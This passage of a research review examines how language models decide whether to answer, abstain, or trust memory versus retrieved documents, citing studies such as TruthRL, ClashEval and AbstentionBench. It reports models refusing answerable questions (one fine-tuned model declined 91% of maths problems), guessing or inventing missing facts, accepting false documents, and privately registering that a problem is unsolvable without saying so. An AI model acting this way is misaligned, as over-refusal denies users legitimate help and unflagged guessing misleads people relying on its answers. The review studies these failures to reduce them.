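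Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 20% on the test half of the data, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32% to 42%. Multiplying the output by a thousand helped less, leaving 26% of unanswerable questions answered. A tenfold increase in the output of the commitment-promoting components cut refusals of answerable questions to about 6%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the late correction is weak in itself. However, amplifying a component a thousandfold overwhelms the rest of the network, so the result is limited evidence of how the models normally operate.

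Two of their results do not fit well with the picture of an early push to answer and a weak late brake. Switching off the commitment-promoting components made models answer more, when under that picture it should have made them decline more. Changes from declining to answering outnumbered the reverse by 31.7% to 3.4%. This happened because these components contribute more on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so removing them destroys the model's ability to tell the two apart. The models also declined 32% of the answerable questions, so they were too cautious about as often as they were too ready to answer, and a stronger brake would not fix that.

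Reading the components separately works better than strengthening them. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to use the individual contributions of the circuit's components to decide whether to answer. It made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 points more than the margin alone. Its AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.782 for the margin on the same test data. An identical network given randomly chosen components from outside the circuit reached about 69%, no better than the margin. The circuit evidently contains information that is lost when the model adds up the contributions.

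The gain comes mostly from fewer wrongful refusals, which fell from 32% to 13%. The published figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions answered anyway fell only from 30% to about 25%. A stricter threshold would lower that share further but would also increase refusals.

Some of the remaining errors are debatable. In one example, a passage about a Scottish election reports that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and the question is whose key figures returned to parliament. Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." The study counts this as a failure to abstain, although the reply corrects the mistake in the question.

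### Fine-tuning on refusals

The oldest of these training methods teaches refusal by example. R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model on questions it cannot answer, with "I don't know" as the target answer. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues built a version of R-Tuning as a baseline. They asked the model each training question 256 times, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if every attempt was wrong, and then trained the model to imitate the resulting answers.

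Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B were trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. When the models answered without documents, R-Tuning reduced Llama's wrong answers from 53% to 34% of all questions on average, but its correct answers also fell, from 32% to 20%. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 61% to 11%, but it lost more than half of its correct ones.

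Training on correct answers alone, without the refusals, has a different danger. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured it on one of Google's PaLM 2 models in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first sorted facts by whether the model had already learned them. They asked the model each question 170 times, with varying example questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts.

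The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did no harm if training stopped at the best moment, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. If training went on until the model had learned them all, it got worse at recalling other facts. Of the questions the model had always got right before this training, a copy trained only on unknown facts still got 95.6% right if training stopped early, but only 55.8% if training ran to the end. The damage also spread between subjects, so learning where obscure places are could cause mistakes about who founded a company.

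Gekhman and colleagues suggest that when a model is trained to give answers it has no basis for, it learns to guess as well as learning the facts. They tested a single model on short factual questions, and they equate hallucination with lower accuracy on test questions. Meta nevertheless took such findings into account when it trained Llama 3, by matching the fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pre-training.

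Relabelling the unknown facts as "I don't know" prevented most of the damage. With half of the training examples relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without relabelling, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Per 100 questions, relabelling therefore reduced wrong answers from 57 to about 22 and correct answers from 43 to about 36, a much better trade-off than R-Tuning achieved in Wei and colleagues' test.

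### Separate rewards for right, wrong and declined answers

Imitation requires someone to decide in advance which questions the model should decline, even though the model keeps changing as it trains. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by letting the model respond and then scoring the response. Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

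If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, the expected reward for giving it is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. If declining earns *a*, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{1+a}{2}$$

A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and declining to answer scores *a*. With *a* = 0, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong, which matches a confidence target of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scoring scheme. Ordinary training for accuracy gives declining the same score as a wrong answer, so *a* = −1 and the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right.

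The training algorithm is not given *p*. It has the model answer each question several times, then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. In a group of one refusal and one wrong answer, the average is −0.5, so the refusal becomes more likely. In a group of one refusal and one correct answer, the average is 0.5, so the refusal becomes less likely. The model thus learns to decline questions it usually answers incorrectly. If a refusal scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, training never favors refusing, and refusals disappear.

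Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with four different rewards for declining to answer. The table gives the model's results on CRAG with retrieved documents in the prompt. Before training, the model answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly.

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
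| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 24% |

In the table, raising the reward from −1 to 0 removes 20 errors per 100 questions and loses fewer than four correct answers. The last step removes fewer than four further errors and loses six correct answers. Wei and colleagues consider a reward of 0 the best choice, but they judge by correct answers minus wrong ones, so each error cancels one correct answer. If an error cancels three, the last row does best. If it cancels nine, as it might for the pharmacist, every row scores worse than a model that always declines.

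Models trained with TruthRL lost fewer correct answers than those trained with R-Tuning. On CRAG without documents, TruthRL training reduced Llama's wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%, while its correct answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%. Wei and colleagues argue that the model has learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. On the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the model declined to answer 84.5% of the time.

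Comparing this model with the one that almost never declines gives a rough idea of how well it detects its own errors. On CRAG, it gave 10% fewer correct answers and 72% fewer wrong ones than that model. If its confidence scores follow bell curves of equal width, as assumed earlier for GPT-5-mini, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91. The same calculation for Qwen gives 0.88. On the three question sets not used in training, the two models' AUROCs are between 0.73 and 0.84. These figures are approximate because they come from comparing separately trained models, but much of the improvement seems specific to the kind of question used in training. On other questions, the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as methods that need no training.

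More elaborate rewards didn't help. In one variant, Wei and colleagues gave a full point for declining any question that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The simpler reward still did better, and they suspect that the list of failures went out of date as the model learned.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A reward for declining builds one threshold into the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, leave the threshold to the user. Their model always answers, but adds a number *q* for how likely the answer is to be right. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared distance between *q* and that outcome. The expected reward is

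$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The slope of the expected reward with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals *p*, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right.

If "40 mg" has a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.09 with an honest confidence of 0.3 and −0.27 with a claimed confidence of 0.9. A refusal counts as a wrong answer and earns zero with *q* = 0. Answering with honest confidence therefore earns a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right is above zero, and ordinary accuracy training also rewards such guesses. Here, though, the guess comes with a low confidence score, so a pharmacy can choose to hide every answer below 0.95.

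The choice of a squared penalty matters because a logarithmic penalty, which also rewards honest confidence, can grow without limit. Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic penalty can give a model a higher reward for wrong answers. If a model has a 30% chance of being right and reports that confidence honestly, its expected reward is about −0.31. It would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report zero confidence. By the same formula, this holds whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

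Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with only one, and the rest with neither. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 63.0% accuracy and training with the new reward reached 62.1%, but the new reward reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence only reduced the gap to 0.34.

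But calibration improved much more than discrimination. On HotpotQA, the new model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69. The probabilities the ordinary model gave to the words in its answers were badly calibrated but had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.72. On six other question sets, the new model was ahead by 0.68 to 0.60, though its calibration gap widened to 0.21. That is about half the untrained model's gap, but an answer marked 80% might still be right only 60% of the time. The new model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

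The results for mathematics were similar. The calibration gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with no real loss of accuracy. A variant first trained to imitate another model's written analyses of uncertainty had better AUROCs, 0.78 on mathematics and 0.66 elsewhere, but its accuracy outside mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the imitation stage. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation stage made the model forget other things, which would fit Gekhman and colleagues' findings.

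### Side effects

R-Tuning produced the most extreme case of a model declining questions it could answer. In Wei and colleagues' test, a model trained with R-Tuning on CRAG declined 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Refusals don't explain the whole drop, because fine-tuning on short correct answers, without any refusals, also cut accuracy to 16.3%. A hospital that used R-Tuning to train its assistant on drug facts might find that it could no longer calculate a dose. The model trained with TruthRL could still do the mathematics, answering 84.6% of the problems correctly and declining 2.7%.

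Instructions in the prompt can have a milder version of the same effect. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, told three older OpenAI models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. For GPT-4o, the share of answers given when it should have declined fell from 30% to zero across 50 questions. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each refused one of the ten questions they could have answered, though ten questions are too few to estimate how often this happens. The weaker GPT-3.5-turbo often ignored the instruction, answering 38 of 100 questions that came without any evidence.

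A model can also decline without appearing to, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge tends to answer "no" when the only choices are "yes" and "no". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) showed this with four models and seven question sets in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. They sorted the questions by whether each model had correct knowledge, wrong knowledge or none, then asked each question both as a yes/no question and as a choice between two full statements. The lean towards "no" was stronger in the yes/no form, and it was most marked where knowledge was missing, appearing in 24 of 28 combinations of model and question set.

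If the pharmacist asks whether a rarely prescribed drug interacts with antacids, the model may answer "no" because it has no information, but she will take that to mean the drugs are safe to combine. Abstention training doesn't cause this bias toward "no", and a benchmark that counts refusals would miss it because "no" looks like an answer. Step-by-step reasoning usually made the bias worse.

Offering "I don't know" as a third choice reduced the bias for most models. GPT-4o changed more than half of its "no" answers to "I don't know" on questions where it lacked knowledge. But the small Qwen model also switched away from 60% of its correct "no" answers on questions where it had the knowledge. Song and colleagues found a simpler remedy that helped three of the four models. They labeled the choices A for yes and B for no, so that the model never had to write "no". The pharmacist could label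 the choices this way herself, or avoid the yes/no form by asking which interactions the drug has.

Training models to reason also makes them less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary fact. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is not given. An automated judge, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, checked whether each reply expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem.

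Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy on answerable problems had improved, and they often made up information missing from the problem. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Model size had almost no effect on abstention.

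The likely cause is a reward given only for verifiably correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues, who propose this as a hypothesis, also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from examples and from human preferences, then fell in the last stage, which used this kind of reward. Wei and colleagues' experiment supports the hypothesis, since refusals nearly disappeared when declining earned the same reward as a wrong answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain restored some of the lost abstention without markedly increasing unnecessary refusals. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 24% figure may not apply to current ones.

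### Whether the signal is missing or unused

A model that answers when it shouldn't may have a usable signal that it lacks the knowledge to answer and fail to act on it, or it may have no such signal. Better rewards can fix the first problem but not the second.

The work on unanswerable questions mostly supports the first explanation. Nguyen and colleagues could read a better decision from a model's components than the model itself made. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but don't report this in their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues saw the same gap in reasoning models' written output, which often expressed uncertainty during the reasoning but still ended in a definite answer.

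But recognizing an unanswerable question is a different test from recognizing a misremembered fact. The question about the dog omits its weight, and any careful reader can notice that without knowing anything about prednisone. The pharmacist's question about a maximum dose is complete and has a correct answer. Nothing in its wording shows whether the model learned that answer, so the evidence has to come from the model's memory. Nguyen and colleagues state that their study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

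Even among unanswerable questions, some of a model's apparent self-knowledge may come from how the questions are worded. One small network was right on 92% of the KUQ questions, where many of the unanswerable ones sound like open research problems. It was right on about 76% of the questions in SelfAware, a set it had not trained on.

The signal looks weaker for misremembered facts. Damani and colleagues trained a second full-size model solely to predict whether the first one's answers were right. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 in mathematics, but only 0.66 on HotpotQA and 0.58 on other datasets. Joglekar and colleagues' confession training did not carry over to hallucinations, which also suggests a weak signal, since a model can't report a fabrication it doesn't detect.

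Nguyen and colleagues also cite work on entity-recognition circuits, which respond to familiar names and can cause hallucinations when they misfire. This suggests how a signal can exist and still mislead. A drug's name may be familiar from hundreds of articles about its side effects, while its maximum dose appeared in the training data once or not at all. A signal that tracks the name would make the model more likely to answer a question about the dose.

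Neither explanation is right for every fact. TruthRL removed 72% of the errors on CRAG while losing 10% of the correct answers, which would not have been possible if the model had no signal about its own memory. But the method did less well on other question sets, so the signal is not both strong and general. Training seems to teach a model to use whatever evidence it has. That should help with drug A in the earlier example, where the model's answers vary, but not with drug C, where the model consistently makes the same error and only the current label would reveal it.

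## When a model's memory and a retrieved document disagree

When a model remembers a different dose from the one on a retrieved drug label, the model may have misremembered or the label may contain a mistake. Either source can help catch an error in the other, but often nothing in the prompt shows which dose is correct.

### ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how six models handled such conflicts. GPT-4o wrote 1,294 short-answer questions from web pages about drug dosages, recent news, Olympic records, and the dates, names and places in Wikipedia articles. The 249 drug questions came from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians. Each model first gave a prior answer from memory, then answered again with the relevant page in the prompt. Some versions of the page contained the correct fact and others a false one.

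The false facts ranged from subtle to absurd. The researchers multiplied doses, records and news figures by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. They used three levels of change for names, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

Prior bias is a model's tendency to keep a wrong prior answer when the document is right, and context bias is its tendency to adopt a wrong document's answer when its prior answer was right. ClashEval measures both because a model that ignores documents would get full marks on a test with only false ones, and a model that copies documents would get full marks on a test with only correct ones.

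One question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but the correct answer is 30 mg.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The model corrected its mistake when given the correct document, but it also accepted a document that gave 45 mg, 50% above the true limit. It rejected the absurd 300 mg but was still wrong, because it fell back on the 20 mg it remembered. It also rejected 12 mg, which is closer to 20 mg than 45 mg is, so distance from the remembered figure can't fully explain which documents it accepted. Only the row with the correct document counts towards the two biases, because in the other rows both sources are wrong.

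Even an absurd document can lead a model to the correct answer. From memory, GPT-4o gave Ivan Rybovalov's birthplace as Kharkiv. When the page gave it as "Simpsonsopolis", the model answered Simferopol, which is correct. The garbled name was apparently close enough to the real one to prompt the right memory.

The table shows what each model did when exactly one of its two sources was right. In the remaining cases, the model gave a third answer.

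| Model | Prior answer right: kept it | Prior answer right: followed the false document | Document right: followed it | Document right: kept its wrong prior answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 90% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 88% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 86% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 90% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 84% | 6% |
| Llama-3 | 21% | 53% | 79% | 4% |

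All six models relied too readily on retrieved documents, a tendency called context bias, and seldom kept a wrong answer from memory. General ability was a poor predictor of context bias, since GPT-4o led a popular chatbot ranking at the time but had the second-worst context bias of the six.

Wu and colleagues also report bias figures half as large, such as 30% for GPT-4o instead of 61%. The smaller figures are consistent with counting errors as a share of all cases, with each of the two kinds of conflict making up half. On that basis, a model that always copied the document or always ignored it would be right 50% of the time. Llama-3 scored exactly 50%, GPT-4o 61.5% and Claude Opus 74.3%.

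The 61% is an average over subtle and absurd errors, so the rate for believable errors is higher. The test also contains far more false documents than a real collection would, so the rate doesn't measure how often a deployed system goes wrong. The questions contain some mistakes too. One published example gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require an average speed of more than 700 km/h.

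The drug questions were among the hardest, even with a correct page in the prompt. GPT-4o got 58% of them right from memory and 86% with the page, compared with 99% of the name questions with the page. At that rate, the pharmacist would still get a wrong answer to about one drug question in seven when the prompt includes the correct page.

### What makes a model believe the document

The larger the error in a document, the less often the models adopted it. This tendency protects better against a misplaced decimal point than against an old label, because the limit on an old label is usually a believable number. The strength of the effect varied between models. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus followed the false document 30% less often than GPT-4o.

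Models also followed documents less when they were more confident in their prior answers. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability the model had given to the tokens in its prior answer. For each rise of 10 percentage points in that probability, the model became 4.5 points less likely to follow the document in the subject with the largest effect, and about one point less likely in the subject with the smallest.

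Relying on memory in proportion to confidence is sensible if the confidence is well founded, but on drug questions it wasn't. GPT-4o's average probability for its prior answers was 82%, but only 58% of them were right. Llama-3's average was 79%, and only 32% were right. A model that relies on its memory when its confidence is this inflated will reject some correct labels.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model follows a retrieved document. The standard prompt in ClashEval told the models to use the retrieved text to answer the question, so a model that repeated a false fact was doing roughly what it had been told. In a separate test, a looser prompt invited GPT-4 to use its own judgement as well, and it followed documents less often, especially when it was confident. Part of what ClashEval calls bias is therefore the model following instructions, which a developer can change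 by rewording the prompt. Whether that improves the answers depends on whether the model's memory or the retrieved documents are more often right.

When Wu and colleagues gave two models four extra pages that resembled the question, both models followed the false fact less often, but they also followed the correct one less often. GPT-4o's rate fell from 58% to 38% for the false fact and from 90% to 87% for the correct one. The trade-off was worse for Claude Opus, whose rate fell from 29% to 24% for the false fact and from 90% to 78% for the correct one.

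### Choosing by probability

A simple correction is to generate one answer from memory and one with the document, then keep whichever the model gave the higher average probability. This works only moderately well because a document in the prompt raises nearly all probabilities, which favors the answer that uses it. The calibrated version instead ranks the memory answer's probability among those of all the model's memory answers, ranks the other answer's probability among those of all its answers with documents, and compares the two ranks.

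The calibrated version raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the balanced mix of conflicts from 61.5% to 75.4%. Randomly replacing answers with the model's prior answers until prior bias was equally high gave only 57.5%, so the probabilities carry information. But while the correction reduces bias toward the document, it increases prior bias. The first two columns below are double the published figures, to match the earlier table.

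| Model | Followed a false document | Kept a wrong prior answer | Correction helps if the document is wrong in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% → 21% | 4% → 17% | 25% of conflicts |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% → 22% | 6% → 29% | 37% of conflicts |
| Llama-3 | 53% → 22% | 4% → 38% | 52% of conflicts |

The last column follows from the other two. For GPT-4o, the correction prevents 40 errors per 100 conflicts in which the document is wrong and causes 13 per 100 in which it is right. The two effects balance when the document is wrong in about a quarter of conflicts, counting only choices of the wrong source, not third answers. A pharmacy with a well-kept collection of labels should expect the label to be right in far more than three-quarters of its disagreements with a model's memory, so it would do better without the correction. The correction also requires token probabilities, which some model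 providers don't reveal.

### Newer models

ClashEval's scores are out of date, since its models date from 2024 or earlier. A broader test from April 2026 suggests that the basic weakness has persisted. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li and Chu, 2026) tested 27 models from three families and added the user as a third source. Most models relied more on a document's assertions than on the user's, and post-training strengthened this preference. If the pharmacist types that she thinks the limit is 60 mg but the label says 40 mg, most of these models would lean towards the label.

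Li and Chu call most of the models impressionable because the models could not tell helpful outside information from harmful. Training on varied combinations of the sources made them considerably better at this. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, using training examples that differed in whether the model knew the answer and whether the document was informative.

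The opposite failure still occurs. In Zeng and colleagues' guideline test, models often recognised a revision without fully using it. A low prior bias on short factual questions therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will apply a new guideline to a patient.

### Astute RAG

In *ASTUTE RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) collected ten Google results for each of about a thousand questions and found that roughly 70% of the passages did not contain the answer. For 19% of the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right either from memory or with the passages, but not both. Memory was correct in 47% of these conflicts and the passages in 53%, so always trusting either one would give the wrong answer in about half of them.

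Astute RAG needs no training and no access to the model's probabilities. It has the model write text from its pre-trained knowledge and then treat that text as one more passage alongside the retrieved ones.

1. The model writes a short passage from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add.
2. It sorts all the passages, each labelled as its own memory or as retrieved, into groups that agree with one another, and drops the irrelevant ones.
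3. It proposes an answer for each group, compares how reliable the groups are, and picks one.

In one example, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage named Zachary Levi, and one retrieved passage seemed to support this. Four other retrieved passages named Jason Lee. After comparing the two groups of passages, the model correctly chose Jason Lee.

The table gives accuracy over four sets of questions.

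| Model | Memory only | Ordinary RAG | Best rival method | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5% | 55.5% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3% | 53.7% | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-Large | 51.1% | 54.7% | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 40.2% | 48.3% | 51.2% | 51.3% |

With Claude, Astute RAG chose the correct source in about 80% of conflicts. Its biggest advantage was on a separate set where every retrieved passage was unhelpful. Ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points below memory alone on that set, while Astute RAG came close to matching it.

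Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a capable model. With the small Mistral-Nemo, it beat the best competing method by only 0.1 points. In a later test by another group, which used GPT-3.5 and deliberately falsified documents, it scored 43%, against 44% for ordinary RAG.

The third step also has a weakness that a better model won't remove, because it gives weight to how many passages agree and whether different sources confirm one another. A model that learned the old 60 mg limit probably learned it from the same web pages that the search now retrieves. Those pages and the model's memory would then seem to confirm one another, and they would outnumber the one current label. A pharmacy can avoid some of this problem by removing superseded labels from the collection the model searches.

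### Adding the option to decline

Astute RAG picks the better of the available answers, which doesn't help when memory and the documents are both wrong. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish four situations in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*: both sources are right, only memory is right, only the documents are right, or neither is right. In the last case, the model should decline to answer. They built a set of 36,266 multiple-choice questions covering all four situations, with "I don't know" among the options.

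Their system, BRIDGE, first has a component called the allocator estimate how far the question calls for documents and how far for memory, as two shares that add up to 100%. It then breaks the question into smaller ones and divides them between a search engine and the model's memory in those proportions. A scorer compares the resulting texts by similarity. If memory and documents appear to agree, the model uses everything. Otherwise the system calculates a trust score for each source:

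$$T_{\text{doc}} = r\,(S_{\text{doc}} + 1 - S_{\text{mem}}) \qquad T_{\text{mem}} = (1-r)\,(S_{\text{mem}} + 1 - S_{\text{doc}})$$

Here *r* is the share the allocator gives to documents. *S*<sub>doc</sub> measures how well the newly retrieved passages match the original document, and *S*<sub>mem</sub> measures how well the newly generated passages match the model's original recollection. Each source's share rises with its own score and falls as the other source's score rises.

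If memory has the higher score, the system follows it when that score is above 0.5 and otherwise declines to answer. If the documents have the higher score, the system follows them when that score is at least 1.1 and declines when it is below 0.5. For scores in between, it rewrites the smaller questions and tries again, and it declines after three failed attempts.

Suppose the label lists 40 mg, every other retrieved document matches it, and the allocator gives documents a share of 80%. If the model recalls 60 mg inconsistently, with *S*<sub>mem</sub> at 0.3, the documents score 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36 and the assistant answers 40 mg. If the model recalls 60 mg consistently, with *S*<sub>mem</sub> at 0.7, they score 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, just short of the threshold. Unless another attempt changes the scores, the assistant then tells the pharmacist "I don't know" even though all the documents are right,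 because the model's error is consistent, like the one for drug C in the earlier example.

With GPT-3.5, accuracy was 78% under BRIDGE, 66% under the best competing method and 54% under ordinary RAG. With the larger Qwen 72B, BRIDGE reached 85% and the best competing method 66%. BRIDGE did worst on questions where neither source was right, choosing "I don't know" on 51% of them with GPT-3.5 and 62% with Qwen. Those rates fell to 8% and 19% when the researchers removed the scoring rules and left the decision to the model.

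The large gains come partly from the design of the questions. Those the model answered correctly from memory came from an older collection of general questions, while those it got wrong concerned facts that changed or appeared after February 2023. The allocator trained on examples labelled according to the same split, so it could do well by recognising questions about recent events. That shortcut may fail on a question about a drug's maximum dose, which looks timeless even if the drug's label changed last month. On three outside question sets, BRIDGE with GPT-3.5 tied with the best rival on one and led by less than two points on the others.

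Dai and colleagues also supplied the "memory" as text, mostly written by GPT-4-turbo, so that all the models would have the same knowledge. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the models were reading the information in the prompt rather than recalling it from training. On one of the outside sets, where the supplied memory was always correct, BRIDGE with GPT-3.5 answered 75% of the questions correctly and declined the other 25%, although it had the right information for every one.

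Similarity is also a poor test of agreement when the sources disagree about a number. Two labels that differ only in "40 mg" and "60 mg" are nearly identical as texts, so the first check may find no conflict. Consistent with this, when BRIDGE misjudged cases in which only the model's memory was right, it mostly classified the two sources as agreeing.

General models have only partly learned many of the facts in specialised fields, so researchers have developed methods for these fields. Li, Wu and Boulet (2025), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Large Language Models in Specialized Domains*, also aim to balance internal and external knowledge. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Select to Know*, do this during training by selecting what the model should learn from both kinds of knowledge and fine-tuning it on the selection. This makes use of the partly learned facts, but if a fact changes after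 fine-tuning, the version in the model's weights becomes outdated, as with any other fact learned in training.

### Whether to search at all

A system can avoid conflicts between sources by skipping the search when the model can answer a question correctly from memory. This saves time and money and keeps misleading pages out of the prompt. The difficulty is that the model has to identify such questions in advance.

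*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to decide whether it needs to search. The first round of reinforcement learning improves the model's answers both from memory and with a search engine. The model then answers each training question several times without search. Questions it gets right at least half the time are labelled as not needing search. In a second round of reinforcement learning, the model learns to predict these labels after reasoning about what it knows. In use, it makes this decision first, then either answers directly or searches.

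*PAIRS* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) needs no training. It has a model answer twice from memory, once directly and once after writing itself a background passage. If the two answers agree, the system returns the answer without searching. If they differ, it searches with both the question and the passage and keeps the documents that fit both.

The table compares each system with a version that always or almost always searches. Accuracy means an exact match with the reference answer, which is a strict standard.

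| System and model | Searches saved | Accuracy, always searching | Accuracy, searching selectively | Memory sufficed when the system relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSearch, Qwen2.5 3B | about a third | 38.1% | 36.0% | 45% |
| AdaSearch, Llama 3.2 3B | about a third | 40.7% | 39.0% | 53% |
| PAIRS, Qwen2.5 7B | about a quarter | 35.6% | 35.0% | 50.5% |

Both systems lost little accuracy by skipping search. Their answers from memory were wrong about half the time, but search often failed too and would rarely have helped. When Chen and colleagues forced a search on the questions PAIRS had answered from memory, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 53.5%.

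A pharmacist's situation is different because the drug label nearly always contains the answer. If looking up a dose gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the model's memory is right 50% of the time on the questions it chooses to answer without searching, then skipping a quarter of the searches would cause about 11 extra errors per 100 questions. The system should search every time, because skipping searches would save only a fraction of a second on some lookups, and malicious pages are not much of a risk in the pharmacy's own database.

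Chen and colleagues checked whether invented numbers were a problem by forcing a search whenever the two agreeing answers contained a number. Accuracy rose by only 0.09 points, and they conclude that hallucination has a limited effect on their system. But that average covers all questions, few of which were affected, so it doesn't show how often the agreed numbers were wrong.

Agreement between two answers from the same memory is also weak evidence that they are correct. Like semantic entropy, PAIRS can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. It compares only two answers, so it will also miss some errors that ten samples would expose.

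AdaSearch gives developers a better way to adjust the risk. They can raise the share of attempts that must be correct before a question counts as known. Lin and colleagues found that requiring more than half to be correct led to more searching and higher accuracy. Giving the model a small penalty for every search worked worse, cutting accuracy to 33.2% with Qwen and 36.2% with Llama, because the models learned to avoid searches they needed.

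Neither study shows how well a frontier model would judge its own knowledge. Lin and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and PAIRS ran on a model of that size. A larger model would know more of the answers, but its judgement of which ones it knows might not improve as much.

### Expertise nobody has written down

Some questions aren't answered in any document. An experienced pharmacist knows when to call the doctor about an unusual prescription, but she may never have written down how she decides. A model advising her new colleague can then only offer a general rule that sounds reasonable.

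*LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025) proposes eliciting an expert's decision rule and giving it to the model. The model first generates a list of factors that might matter, and the expert corrects it. Together they group the factors under a few broader questions. The expert then judges combinations of answers to these questions and, where necessary, combinations of the detailed factors beneath them.

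The obstacle is the number of combinations, since twenty yes-or-no factors give 2<sup>20</sup>, or more than a million. The method reduces the work by assuming monotonicity, which means that improving one factor never turns a "yes" into a "no". If an expert accepts a case, every case at least as good on all factors is also accepted, and if she rejects a case, every case at least as bad on all factors is also rejected.

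Their worked example is a research team deciding whether to apply for a grant. It has seven factors and therefore 128 combinations:

- The expert rejects a project that fits the call and has a ready organisation, a feasible plan and sound finances, but lacks partners, a compliance plan and an impact plan. Any project without those last three is also out, which settles 16 combinations.
- She accepts a project with everything except a ready organisation and sound finances. Whatever the answers on those two, the project is acceptable, which settles 4 more.
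- She rejects a project that has everything except a good fit with the call. All 64 combinations without a good fit are therefore out, 56 of them newly settled.
- She accepts a project with a good fit, a ready organisation, sound finances and a compliance plan, but nothing else. This settles another 7.

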